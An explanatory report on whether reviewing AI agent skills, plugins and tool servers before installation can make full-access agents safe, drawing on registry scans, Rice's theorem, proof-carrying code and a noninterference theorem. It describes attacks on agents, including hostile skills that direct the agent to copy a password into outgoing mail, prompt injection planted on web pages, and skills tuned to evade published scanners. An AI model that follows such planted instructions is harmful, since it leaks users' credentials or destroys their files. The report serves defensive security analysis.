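# Is review before installation enough for AI systems with full access to a computer?

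## What is being admitted, and what it can reach

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop: it receives a task, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses the next action. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, passes it text and executes the actions it chooses, such as opening a file or running a command. Many people run agents on their own computers and extend them with add-ons that strangers wrote. The usual safeguard is a review before installation, in which a person reads the add-on or a program scans it. If nothing looks wrong, the add-on is installed and can then do whatever the agent can do. It is an open question whether such a review can make the arrangement safe, or whether the add-on's actions also need limits while it runs.

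### A file-organising skill

Suppose a user installs a skill to tidy a cluttered downloads folder. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill needs only one file, SKILL.md, with a name, a description of at most 1,024 characters, and free text in any form. The file-organising skill has a page of instructions on sorting documents by type and date, and a short script that moves them.

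Installing the skill means copying its folder to a place where the harness looks for skills. At the start of the next session, the harness gives the model the skill's name and description. When the user asks for a tidy-up, the model judges the description relevant and the harness loads the full instructions. Following them, the model calls for the script, which the harness starts as a process on the user's machine. The model gets only the script's output. As Li and colleagues point out, the source code never enters the text the model works from, so the model cannot detect what else the script did.

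That process has full local access, meaning it can read, write, run and send anything the user's account can. It can read, overwrite or delete the downloads folder, tax returns, the browser's stored data and the keys that log the user in to remote servers. It can start any program the user could start, including one it has just fetched from the internet, and send whatever it has read to any address the machine can reach. It can also edit the files of standing instructions that many agents load at startup, which would change how the agent behaves even in sessions that don't use the skill.

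The operating system does not stop any of this, because desktop systems grant access mainly by account. When a process tries to open a file, the system checks the file's permissions against the account the process runs under, and the script runs under the user's account. The file organiser has no separate identity to which a narrower rule could apply. macOS does show a prompt before a program opens certain folders, but it does so per application, and the application here is the agent, which the user has probably approved already. The account's own limits still apply, so the script cannot read another user's private files, or change protected system files without an administrator's password.

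*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies two old terms from computer security to skills. Ambient authority is power that a program has because of where it runs, without presenting anything to claim it. A confused deputy is a program that holds such power legitimately and uses it on behalf of someone who should not have it. A skill can direct an agent that already has many privileges, without adding any new ones to the machine. If the skill is hostile, it makes the agent a confused deputy.

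How much of this happens silently depends on the harness. OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps, is at the permissive end. According to its security documentation as of May 2026, it can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use the network and, if the user connects WhatsApp, message anyone. By default it runs commands on the host without an approval prompt. Its sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, is off until the user turns it on. The project calls the lack of a prompt a deliberate choice for a machine with one trusted operator. For strong separation between agents, it recommends separate operating-system accounts or separate machines, which implies that the account is the real boundary.

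### Skills, plugins and tool servers

This report uses "component" for anything a user lets in. Besides skills, the common add-ons are plugins and tool servers. A plugin is code that loads into the harness. In OpenClaw, plugins run in the same process as the program that controls the agent, so a limit on the agent's commands might not apply to them. A tool server is a separate program that offers the agent a list of defined operations, usually over the Model Context Protocol, a standard that appeared in November 2024. The server may run remotely, or locally with the user's access. People find and install skills and plugins through a registry, which is a public catalogue.

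Admission review is any check made before a component may run, such as reading, scanning or testing it, proving something about it, or verifying its signature. Runtime enforcement means limits that apply while the component runs and can stop or change an action before it takes effect. Admission alone means reviewing the component once and then placing no limits on what it does.

An earlier design combined mandatory review with limited access. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024, which Li and colleagues use as their point of comparison, ran on the provider's servers and never on the user's computer. The model could call only the operations on each plugin's typed list, and OpenAI reviewed every plugin before publishing it. If a reviewer missed a problem, the plugin could misuse the data the model sent to it but could not open the user's files. Tool servers loosened this arrangement, and skills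 loosened it further. Free text and local scripts replaced the typed list, and the major community registries dropped mandatory review while review was becoming more important.

### Four kinds of admitted thing

Code is the most familiar thing a user admits. A reviewer can read the source of the file organiser's script, search it for suspicious calls, and run it in isolation to see what happens. The script may also pull in packages by other authors, which the user also admits. Among the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined, 2,871 declared dependencies, and 2,830 of these had at least one that was not pinned to an exact version. For such a skill, the reviewer reads the package as it stands today, but the user may get a different version next month.

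Written instructions are in one sense easier to review, because they are plain English rather than compiled code, and a program can find any hidden characters. But their effect depends on how a model interprets them together with the user's request and whatever files are in the folder. Li and colleagues assume a defender who can fully inspect a skill's contents, and still conclude that inspection cannot cover everything those contents will elicit across possible requests. This can cause harm even without an attacker. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *SkillGuard* that a benign skill can lead to a harmful action because agents do not behave the same way each time and may choose an unsafe step towards a legitimate goal. For example, "Remove duplicates" is a sensible instruction in a file organiser, but its safety depends on what the model takes to be a duplicate.

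The user also admits the model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained language model. The weights determine which actions the agent chooses. A reviewer who has them can confirm that the file is the one the developer released, and can run the model on as many test inputs as time allows. But nobody can read the numbers like a script and list what the model will do. The user of a hosted model has only a name and a connection, not the file, and has to rely on the developer's testing.

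A review before installation cannot examine later updates, because they do not exist yet. In the skill format, as Li and colleagues describe it, approval attaches to the skill's identity and not to a particular version of its content. The approval therefore still applies after the content changes, whether the change was made by the author or by someone who has taken over the author's account. Current products make such changes quick. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, edits to a skill's main file take effect within the running session, and the program checks for changes to skills synced from the user's online account about every ten minutes while work is going on. OpenClaw users can update every installed skill with one command. These update mechanisms are convenient and also deliver security fixes, but a review of the original content is not evidence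 about the updated content.

### How far skills reach in practice

A skill that only offers advice on prose style sits in the same registry, and installs the same way, as one that runs shell commands with stored passwords. To find out how common each kind is, Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from two registries, skillsmp and ClawHub, between late July and late August 2026. A language model read every file of each skill and recorded each capability for which it found evidence. It found evidence that half the skills could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could reach credentials such as passwords and access tokens. Seven in ten had at least one capability that the researchers class as elevated.

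The combinations are more informative. The scan found both credential access and network access in 397 skills, which could let a password leave the machine. It found access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an outbound channel together in 628. These skills had all the parts for a leak, but the researchers did not observe data leaking from them.

In the study, very little of this reach appeared to come with bad intent. The scanner rated 5.4% of the skills suspicious or malicious. Of the 1,621 skills in its two highest bands of exposure, it rated 1,306 harmless. A reviewer who looks only for malice would pass those 1,306, perhaps correctly, but a single bad update or misread instruction could still lead any of them to use its reach against the user.

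These percentages are not rates for whole registries, because the sample deliberately left out the most popular skills and the unused ones. The company that built the scanner employs several of the researchers, and no outside party has checked the scanner's labels, which are based on evidence in a skill's files rather than observed behaviour. The study's trial runs recorded shell use for only about one skill in twelve. That count could be too low, because a single run exercises few of a skill's paths, or too high, because shell use also appeared where the researchers ran a control. The study measured how much of the user's authority a skill's contents call on, but a skill can reach the rest as well, since even the 30% of skills with no elevated capability load into a session that has all of those capabilities.

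### What the list of allowed tools binds

The skill format has an optional field, "allowed-tools", that looks like a permission list. An author might list a file-reading tool and certain commands there. A user who sees that field in the file organiser could reasonably conclude that the skill can use only those tools.

Listing tools in this field does not limit a skill to those tools. The specification defines the field as a list of tools "pre-approved to run", marks it experimental and warns that support may vary. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, cited the field soon after publication as an example of how under-specified the format is. In Claude Code, the list removes approval prompts for the named tools during the turn that invokes the skill. Every other tool remains callable under the user's ordinary settings. Anthropic states that a skill can grant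 itself broad access this way, and advises users to review the field before running Claude Code in a repository that contains skills. Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's own kit for building agents does not read the field, so it has no effect there. Claude Code also has a companion field that removes tools for the length of a turn, but the skill's author writes that one too, so it can prevent accidents but cannot constrain the author.

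Few authors use the list, and those who do mostly get it wrong. Of 6,061 skills whose header Pandey and colleagues could parse, 770 declared any tools. They compared each declaration with what the files suggested the skill could do:

| Declaration against inferred capability | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out something the skill can do | 457 | 59% |
| Lists something the skill does not need | 304 | 39% |
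| Matches | 166 | 22% |

The first two rows overlap because 157 skills made both errors. Leaving something out misleads a reviewer, but the prompts for whatever is missing stay in place. Only listing too much changes what happens on the machine, because it switches off prompts for no reason. The format has no term for credentials or for environment variables, where programs often keep them, so even a careful author cannot declare the access a reviewer would most want to know about.

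Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions found the opposite, that developers asked for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues convincingly attribute the difference to enforcement. Those platforms stopped an app from using any permission it had not requested, whereas skill authors lose nothing by leaving a permission out.

### The question, and three answers to it

Li and colleagues write *A* for the set of all actions available to the agent and *D* for the set that a skill declares. The user looks at *D*, but installation grants *A*. Without further controls after installation, the review is the user's only protection against actions in *A* that the skill did not declare.

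Review before installation has to be right about every component, every input that component will later meet, and every later version of it. If a user has 50 components, each updated ten times, and each review has a one-in-a-thousand chance of clearing a harmful version, the chance of at least one getting through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, assuming the errors are independent. These figures are invented, and a real user may install five skills and never update them, but the risk grows with each component and update. Inputs are a harder problem because nobody can count them in advance. Under full local access, one error is enough to expose everything the account can reach.

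One answer is that thorough review suffices. Ordinary practice supports this, since people have installed desktop programs for decades on little more than a check and the publisher's name, and most of them have been fine. Review also adds no overhead once the component is running. Official advice to users relies on it. Li and colleagues quote the recommendation to "only install Skills from trusted sources", and OpenClaw tells users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them. OpenClaw's security page also tells users to treat the folder of installed skills as trusted code, so the user's reading is the only check between untrusted and trusted.

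Another answer is that review and runtime limits are both necessary because they catch different problems. Pandey and colleagues take this view of their own method, which profiles what a skill can do. They say the profile helps a registry or a user decide, but cannot establish that the agent will use those capabilities safely. Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the classic principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, not just the first. They would have each skill declare its permissions before it loads and have the harness enforce them.

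The last answer relies mainly on containment and uses review to filter out what is obviously bad. On this view, operators should assume that something bad will get in, or that something good will go wrong, and limit the damage it can do. But the limits must still allow the software to do its job. A file organiser confined to the downloads folder cannot touch the tax returns, but it can still delete every download, because the user installed it to move and delete files there. OpenClaw's security guidance similarly advises operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to keep the damage small, though OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default.

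## Theory: what can be proved about code before it runs

A mathematical result from 1951 implies that no program can read every script and determine, without error, whether running it will do harm. If such a program could exist, review alone would be enough for scripts. Web browsers and the Linux kernel depend on checkers that guarantee certain properties of code before it runs, but these properties are much narrower than harmlessness, and the checkers reject some safe code.

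### Why no checker is right about every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in his doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has that property. A behavioural property concerns what a program does, such as whether a script ever sends a file off the machine. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a script contains the word "delete", which any search tool can check.

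The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program will ever send a file. To learn whether a program P stops on an input x, someone could give the checker a new program that first simulates P on x, with no access to the network, and then sends a file. The new program sends a file if and only if P stops. The checker would therefore solve Turing's problem, so it cannot exist. The same construction works for deleting a file or reading a password.

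Viruses have a more direct argument of their own. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, counted as a virus any program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure D that takes any program and always returns the right answer, "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Write a program CV, for "contradictory virus", that runs D on CV itself. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects other programs.
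3. Suppose D returns "virus" for CV. Then CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. Suppose D returns "not a virus". Then CV infects other programs, so it is a virus, and D is wrong again.
5. D must return one answer or the other, and both are wrong. So there is no such D.

Step 2 is straightforward because a program can read its own file. Keeping D secret would not help, because the argument shows that D does not exist, which is a stronger result than showing that attackers could beat it. Cohen (1987) also argued, in *Computer Viruses*, that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

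These proofs assume unlimited memory. Real computers have a fixed amount, so a checker could in principle work through every state a machine can be in. But one gigabyte of memory holds about 8.6 billion bits, which gives 2 to the power of 8.6 billion possible states, far too many to check in practice.

A better objection is that CV is a contrived program, and the theorem does not imply that ordinary scripts are hard to judge. A competent reader can see that a twenty-line script only moves PDFs into a folder. Cohen pointed out that a defender can write a check that detects any particular virus, but that an attacker can also write a virus that evades any particular check. A registry that publishes its scanner makes such evasion easier, because attackers can test a malicious skill against the scanner before submitting it.

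Cohen also ran into a problem of definition that I'd consider more troublesome for reviewers than the logic.

A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus, even though it is working as intended. A virus uses the same operating system services as any other program, on behalf of the same user, and those services have legitimate uses. The file organiser has this problem too. The same delete operation can remove a duplicate, as the user wanted, or destroy the only good copy of a contract. Before anyone can check code for a property, someone has to define that property without referring to what the user intended.

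### Refusing what cannot be proved safe

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still avoid accepting any bad program by rejecting every program it cannot analyse, including CV. The only drawback of rejecting CV is a false alarm, since CV would infect nothing if it ran after being rejected.

A checker is sound for a property if every program it accepts has that property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. To be useful, a sound checker must also accept most of the code people want to run, and authors must be able to rewrite rejected code so that it passes. Three widely used checkers illustrate the trade-offs.

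In the 1990s, web browsers began to run compiled Java programs from strangers inside web pages. Before such a program starts, Java's bytecode verifier checks that each compiled instruction receives data of the right type, so that the program cannot, for example, treat a number as a memory reference. Where two paths through the code meet, the verifier keeps only the type information that holds on both. Suppose a program stores a number in a slot on one path and a reference on the other, and later checks a flag to tell which it stored before using it. The program would run correctly, but the verifier rejects it because it does not track the connection between the flag and the slot. Ordinary Java compilers do not produce code like this, and few programmers notice the restriction.

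WebAssembly is a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Its designers made it easy to validate by allowing a jump to go only to the boundary of a block that encloses it, which lets a validator check the types in a single pass. The validator rejects a function that has a type error, even if the error is in a branch that can never execute.

The rejection of safe programs is most visible in eBPF, a facility for running small programs, such as network traffic filters, inside the Linux kernel. A memory error there could crash or expose the whole machine. The eBPF verifier follows the possible paths through a program and tracks the range of values that each register could hold. It rejects the program if a memory access might fall outside the permitted area, or if it cannot establish that the program finishes. Until 2019 it rejected every loop, even one that ended after ten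 rounds. It now accepts a loop if it can follow it to the end within a fixed limit. It still rejects some safe code because it does not track the arithmetic relation that makes the code safe, and programmers often respond by adding a bounds check that the program does not need.

### Proofs that travel with the code

The verifiers for Java, WebAssembly and eBPF have to work out why a program is safe. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula proposed that the supplier do this work instead and send the result with the program. The host, which is the system that will run the code, first publishes a safety policy. This policy contains rules for what each operation requires and an interface that specifies what must be true when the code starts and when it returns.

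A simple procedure computes a logical formula, called the verification condition, from the program and the policy. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. The supplier finds a proof and attaches it to the code. The host recomputes the formula from the code it received, checks that the proof proves that formula, and can then run the code any number of times without further safety checks.

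Checking a proof is easier than finding one. To find a proof, the supplier may need extensive analysis or human help, and must supply an invariant for every loop, which is a statement that holds on each pass through the loop. The host only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Necula reported that a naive checker for his proof language takes a couple of pages of code. A small checker is easier to get right, which matters because an error in it voids the guarantee. Linux developers have had to fix several errors in the much larger eBPF verifier that let unsafe programs through.

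The host does not need to trust the supplier. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula to be proved changes and the old proof normally fails. If the proof still holds, the altered code is also safe. A digital signature does not show that code is safe, only who produced it, and Necula noted that trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

His worked example, a hand-written machine-code function that adds up the integers in a list, shows how little such a proof may cover. The proof establishes that the function reads only valid memory and, if it finishes, leaves an integer in the result register. It does not establish that the function finishes or that the integer is the correct sum, so a function that always returned zero would satisfy the same policy.

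Necula and Lee had already applied the method to code that runs inside an operating-system kernel in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). In the main case study, they wrote packet filters, which select the network traffic a program receives. The established approach, the BSD Packet Filter, interpreted filters in a restricted language without loops and checked every memory reference at run time. According to Necula, the filters with proofs followed the same safety policy and ran ten times faster.

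This is the strongest example in favor of review before running, because the proof replaced all the runtime checks. But packet filters are tiny, and Necula doubted that proving properties of finished programs this way would scale to programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that generate a proof as they translate a program.

### Checking only that the guards are there

Another approach enforces safety at run time and uses the check before loading to make sure that this enforcement will happen. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) wanted to load an untrusted module into a larger application's memory without letting it damage the rest. They gave each module its own stretch of memory, in which all addresses begin with the same bits.

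Some instructions write or jump to an address that nobody can determine in advance. Before each of these, a modified compiler inserts two instructions that replace the leading bits of the address with those of the module's own addresses. A stray write can then corrupt only the module itself. The inserted instructions use registers that the rest of the module never modifies, so even if the code jumps past the first inserted instruction, the address still falls inside the module.

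When the application loads the module, a verifier checks every place where the code changes one of these reserved registers. It rejects the module unless it can confirm that the register holds a valid address by the time the code uses it. This check does not depend on the module's purpose or its author's honesty. It also does not require trust in the compiler, because the verifier examines the compiler's output.

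On a set of C programs, the guards on writes and jumps added about 4% to running time on average, but they did not stop a module from reading the rest of the application's memory. Guarding reads as well raised the average overhead to about 22% on one type of machine and 18% on the other. The original technique suited only processors with simple, regular instructions. McCamant and Morrisett later devised a version for the more complicated processors in ordinary PCs, which also checks code at load time. They judged most of the other earlier work either insecure or described in too little detail to inspire confidence.

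Memory guards would be of little use if an untrusted module could delete files through the operating system. In the design by Wahbe and colleagues, the module can reach system services only through trusted code that checks whether each request is safe. Similarly, a WebAssembly module can call only the outside functions its host provides, and an eBPF program can call only kernel functions on an approved list. Java's verifier does not stop a program from deleting files, so browsers ran Java programs from web pages under separate access restrictions.

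These checks work because the property is narrow enough to define exactly and because something else already limits what the code can reach. They ensure that the code cannot bypass those limits. They would do much less for the file organiser's script, which runs with full local access. Even if a proof showed that the script never misuses memory, the script could still send the tax returns to a stranger through ordinary requests to the operating system.

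### Source that does not match, and data that has not arrived

Even if a reviewer could analyse source code perfectly, the program that runs might differ from the source. Thompson showed how in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, using the example of a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can execute. An attacker could alter a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program, and adds the same alteration whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler. The attacker can then delete every trace from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads the source of either program finds nothing wrong, and using the altered compiler to rebuild the compiler from its clean source reproduces the alteration.

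Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code. David A. Wheeler offered a partial answer in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. He proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, compiling the source again with the result, and comparing the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, provided that the second compiler does not contain the same alteration and that the build gives identical output each time.

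Checking the machine code that will run, as Necula's method and software fault isolation both do, also closes much of the gap between the code reviewed and the code that runs. Skills' scripts are mostly plain text that an interpreter runs directly, so for them the gap is more likely to come from unpinned packages than from a compromised compiler.

A reviewer also can't see data that a program will fetch after it is installed. Suppose the file organiser downloads a list of sorting rules from its author's website each time it starts. If the script treats the list purely as data, such as "PDFs go in Documents", a checker can consider every possible list and perhaps establish that the script never touches anything outside the downloads folder. Sound checkers work this way, and the eBPF verifier's guarantee covers packets that nobody has sent yet. But if the script executes whatever commands the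 list contains, some possible lists would do harm, so a sound checker would have to reject the script. A reviewer who accepts it is trusting whoever controls the website, both now and in the future.

The text that will determine the script's behaviour may not exist yet at review, so even unlimited computing power would not help the reviewer. Written instructions have the same problem, because the model that follows them also reads text that nobody has seen at that point.

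### A soundness theorem for skills

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, applies the sound-checker approach to agent skills. His tool, SkillFortify, describes a skill's access to eight resources, including the file system, the network, the shell and environment variables. Access to each resource has four levels, from lowest to highest: none, read, write and admin. The tool infers a minimum level from the skill's text. For example, a web address implies at least read access to the network, and a shell command implies write access to the shell.

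The tool then compares the inferred levels with those the skill declares. If no inferred level exceeds the declared one, the theorem states that no run of the skill will exceed its declaration. The proof is a chain of two inequalities:

actual access ≤ inferred access ≤ declared access

The tool checks the second inequality directly. The guarantee depends mainly on the first, which Bhardwaj says holds only for the operations that the tool extracts from the skill. A command that the skill assembles from fragments while running, or an address that it reads from a file, is not extracted, so the theorem does not cover it. The verifier of Wahbe and colleagues rejects any module containing an instruction it cannot verify, but SkillFortify can report a skill as free of violations when it has missed an operation, unless another of its rules flags the skill.

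Even within its scope, the theorem gives a user limited assurance. It requires a declaration to compare against, and few skills include even the list of tools that the format provides for. It also treats the shell as one of eight resources. A skill that declares write access to the shell stays within its declaration when it uses the shell, but with full local access the shell can also reach the files and the network. Bhardwaj also states a theorem about what a correct runtime sandbox would guarantee, but presents the sandbox as a design for future work.

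To test the tool, he generated 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, divided equally among Claude Code skills, OpenClaw skills and configurations for tool servers. The malicious ones covered 13 types of attack. SkillFortify flagged 250 of the malicious skills and missed the other 20 (7.41%). It raised no false alarms on the harmless skills.

| Type of attack | Malicious skills | Missed |
|---|---|---|
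| Taking the name of a private package | 8 | 8 |
| Imitating the name of a popular skill | 8 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 24 | 3 |
| Sending data out over the web | 30 | 2 |
| Three types with one miss each | 74 | 3 |
| The remaining six types | 126 | 0 |

Twelve of the 20 misses were attacks that rely on a deceptive name. No analysis of a skill's contents alone can reliably find these, because the evidence is in the names of other packages. By format, 14 of the misses were tool-server configurations, which contain little text to analyse.

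The test provides little evidence about the theorem. Matching text against known dangerous patterns accounted for all 250 detections. Another rule, which looks for encoded data combined with an outside network address, fired 44 times but found nothing the patterns had missed. Bhardwaj reports this as a negative result, though in his introduction he still credits the combination with finding attacks that patterns alone cannot. He also drew the patterns and the test attacks partly from the same documented incidents, which probably made detection easier. He calls the detection rate a lower bound for attacks visible in a skill's contents. That seems too generous, since each test skill contained only one type of attack and, as he acknowledges, real malicious skills may combine several or hide them better.

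The absence of false alarms needs the most caution. Bhardwaj points out that it does not follow from the theorem, since a sound analysis should, if anything, produce false alarms. He attributes it to the reporting threshold and to the harmless set, whose skills he generated to contain no malicious behaviour. Real harmless skills routinely start interpreters and use the network, and he names this difference as the main reason the result may not hold elsewhere.

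## Theory: when a language model interprets what was admitted

The checkers for Java, WebAssembly and eBPF can give guarantees that hold for any input, because the code alone determines how the program treats that input. A skill also contains text that a language model interprets after the review is over. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some skills, no evidence about the code can justify letting outgoing messages through unchecked. This limit has a different source from the one in Rice's theorem. It exists because the code does not determine what the model will write, so neither a better checker nor more computing power would remove it.

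### One mail skill, two specifications

Their example is a skill that sends email. Its code always calls one function, send_email(body), with whatever body the model supplies. A specification in plain English describes how the model should write that body.

Suppose the skill exists in two versions with identical code and interfaces. In the template version, the specification gives a fixed template, such as "The weekly report is ready". In the copying version, it instructs the model to find a credential, such as a password, in the material it is working from and copy it into the body. A proof about the code, of the kind Necula proposed, could establish that the mail function never reads stored credentials in either version. But in the copying version, the model puts the password in the body, so the function receives it as ordinary text.

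Anyone who reads the two specifications can tell them apart, at least when the instruction is this blunt. Li, Wang and colleagues use the example to show what evidence about code can support on its own, and they treat reading the specification as a separate kind of evidence.

### What counts as a leak

The user's request, the files and web pages the agent reads, the replies it gets from tools, and any secrets among them together make up the context, c. Because the model may act differently each time even in the same context, a skill K and a context c determine a probability distribution over complete runs, written μ(K, c). The skill's behaviour family is the collection of these distributions across all contexts:

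Beh(K) = { μ(K, c) : c is a possible context }

To judge whether the skill is safe, a reviewer needs to know about this whole family. The reviewer can't list every member by auditing K, partly because attackers can write some of the context, for instance on a web page that the agent will read.

Suppose an agent runs many times with one password in its context, and then many times with a different password in the same place. If nobody can tell from the outgoing messages which password was there, the messages do not leak it. Goguen and Meseguer introduced this idea in 1982 and called it noninterference.

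In symbols, let ω be one exit through which data can leave, such as the mail function. Let P(c, s) be the distribution of what leaves through ω when the context is c and the secret is s, counting "nothing was sent" as one possible outcome. The skill passes the test at ω if, for every context c and every two secrets s₀ and s₁,

d( P(c, s₀), P(c, s₁) ) ≤ δ

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and δ is a small tolerance.

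If the model follows the template version faithfully, it sends the same message whatever the password is, so d is 0. If it always follows the copying version, different passwords produce different emails, so d is 1. If it copies the password in 30% of runs and sends the template in the rest, d is 0.3, and the skill fails for any tolerance below 0.3. Encoding or paraphrasing the password would not help an attacker pass, because the test compares the raw bytes sent.

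The test is hard for a reviewer to apply because it compares two distributions in every context, and a trial run gives only one sample from one distribution in one context.

### The theorem

A gate is a rule that turns the findings of a review into a decision about each exit. If the decision is "mediate", something checks or alters each call through that exit before it takes effect. If the decision is "relax", calls go through unexamined. Admitting a system after a favourable review, with no later checks, amounts to relaxing every exit. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) criticises common agent frameworks for a similar default. Once a developer has exposed a tool to the model, the framework treats the model's calls to that tool as authorised.

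*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) builds on a design that assigns each skill one of four verification levels. A person must approve every irreversible call by a skill at the lowest level, and the system asks for approval less often at higher levels. The top level requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill's behaviour stays within its declared capabilities. The earlier paper that introduced the levels called the top level aspirational. One difficulty is defining a skill's behaviour when its text is fixed but the model that reads it is not deterministic.

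Li, Wang and colleagues call a gate δ-sound if, once its decisions are in force, every component in its domain passes the test at every exit. A gate that always mediates is δ-sound if the mediation works. Refusing every call would work, because no information is revealed at an exit if nothing is sent through it.

Now write K₀ for the template version and K₁ for the copying version. The theorem needs two conditions:

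- C1: The review reaches the same judgment on K₀ and K₁, even though K₀ would pass the test with the exit relaxed.
- C2: An attacker can arrange a context in which K₁ fails the test with the exit relaxed.

Theorem 1 states that if C1 and C2 hold, any δ-sound gate that relies only on that judgment must return "mediate" for both versions. The treatment of all other exits stays fixed throughout. The proof is short:

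1. Let J(K) be the judgment that the review reaches on K. By C1, J(K₀) = J(K₁).
2. The gate's decision depends only on the judgment, so it is the same for both versions.
3. Suppose that decision is "relax". By C2, there is a context in which the mail from K₁ differs by more than δ between two secrets, so K₁ fails the test.
4. A δ-sound gate never lets a component in its domain fail the test. This is a contradiction, so the decision must be "mediate" for both.

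K₀ is harmless, but it needs the same checks as a skill that leaks passwords. A programmer whose safe code the eBPF verifier rejects can usually rewrite it so that it passes. The author of K₀ can't do this if the review looks only at code, because any improvement to K₀'s code would also appear in K₁.

The proof never uses the assumption that K₀ is safe, and that assumption might be false. Contexts include text from strangers, and an instruction planted on a web page might lead a model to put the password into the template version's email too. C1 requires a safe version, so it would then fail, and the theorem as stated would not apply. But a sound gate still could not relax the exit, because both versions would leak.

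If a model reliably refused to copy credentials, C2 would not hold, and relaxing the exit might be safe. So whether the theorem applies to a skill depends on the model and the contexts in which it might run, which the skill's code does not determine.

### Evidence that would be enough

The theorem applies only to a review that reaches the same judgment on both versions. A review limited to the code and its interface always does. A review of the specification might not, since a reviewer who works out from the text which data the skill will use could well notice an instruction to copy a password. The theorem then applies only if an attacker can reword the specification so that it changes what the model does without changing what the reviewer works out from it. This is probably easy against a scanner that matches known phrases, but it is much less clear that it would work against a careful human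 reader. Li, Wang and colleagues do not claim that an attacker can do this for every way of reading a specification.

The theorem also would not apply to a sound analysis of the whole agent, including the model, if that analysis could distinguish the two versions. That analysis would have to cover everything the model might do in every context, which nobody can yet do for a large language model.

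Trial runs are the practical substitute. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a method that analyses a skill's text and code together, then tests each suspicion by running the skill in a disposable isolated environment. It decides the outcome from recorded events and fixed rules, not from a model's judgement. If the suspected behaviour does not appear, the method does not treat this as evidence that the skill is harmless, because the agent may have refused on that occasion or the trigger may have been absent. It dismisses a suspicion only if the run demonstrably reached the operation in question under adequate monitoring. This stricter standard for dismissal seems right, because one run in which a dummy password leaves the machine is enough to separate K₁ from K₀, while no number of runs without such an event establishes that a skill passes the test in every context.

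The theorem also does not show whether users are wise to rely on a publisher's identity, for example by installing a skill because a known company signed it.

Li, Wang and colleagues also prove a positive result, Proposition D.1, which describes when evidence about code does suffice. Suppose the code computes each outgoing message as F(v, s), where v is the input that the model or the rest of the program supplies and s is the secret. A gate can relax the exit for every version of the skill with that code if three things hold:

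- A proof establishes that F(v, s₀) = F(v, s₁) for every input and every two secrets, and that the secret has no other effect on whether, when or how often a message goes out.
- Whatever handling remains at the exit depends only on the call itself.
- The distribution of v is the same whatever the secret is.

Under these conditions, each message is a fixed function of an input that carries no information about the secret, so the two distributions in the test are equal and d is 0.

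The condition on v is the hard one, and a proof about code cannot establish it, because it concerns how the model chooses the inputs. The condition holds for a library call whose arguments the code fixes in advance, but it fails for the mail skill, where the model writes the body from a context that contains the password. Even a message with fixed wording can leak information about the secret if the model decides when to send it, since that decision could depend on the secret. Some skills fall outside both the theorem and the proposition.

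The proposition is only partly reassuring for the file organiser. Its script may contact nobody, so no data leaves through the script. But the skill's instructions load into a session where the agent can also send mail and run shell commands, and a review of the script provides no evidence about how the model will use those abilities after reading the instructions.

The theorem and the proposition both concern secrets leaving the machine, and neither covers a skill that deletes the wrong files. Li, Wang and colleagues do not give an argument for that case, but a similar one would seem to work. Under one specification the model would pass duplicate files to a delete function, and under another it would pass contracts.

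### What a reader can check

Li, Wang and colleagues propose a runtime defence, also called PACE, which checks each tool call just before it executes, so they have an interest in showing that review is not enough. However, the theorem does not depend on their software, and a reader can confirm the four steps of the proof from the definitions alone. The proof is worth checking because they disclose that they used generative AI tools to help review their derivations.

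A reader can also test C2 for a particular model by placing a dummy credential in the context and checking whether it appears in the outgoing mail. Nobody can test whether K₀ is safe in every context, but the conclusion does not depend on it.

The proof assumes that mediation works, but doesn't show that any useful form of it does. Refusing every email would satisfy the assumption, but it would make a mail skill useless. The paper doesn't prove that its own defence, PACE, passes the test it applies to review. It uses noninterference as a yardstick without claiming that PACE achieves it, and acknowledges that an observer may learn something from seeing a call refused. The narrower guarantees it does prove depend on people having described each tool's effects correctly and labelled all the sensitive data, which the software cannot confirm. A reader can therefore accept that outgoing email still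 needs a check without accepting that PACE is a good one.

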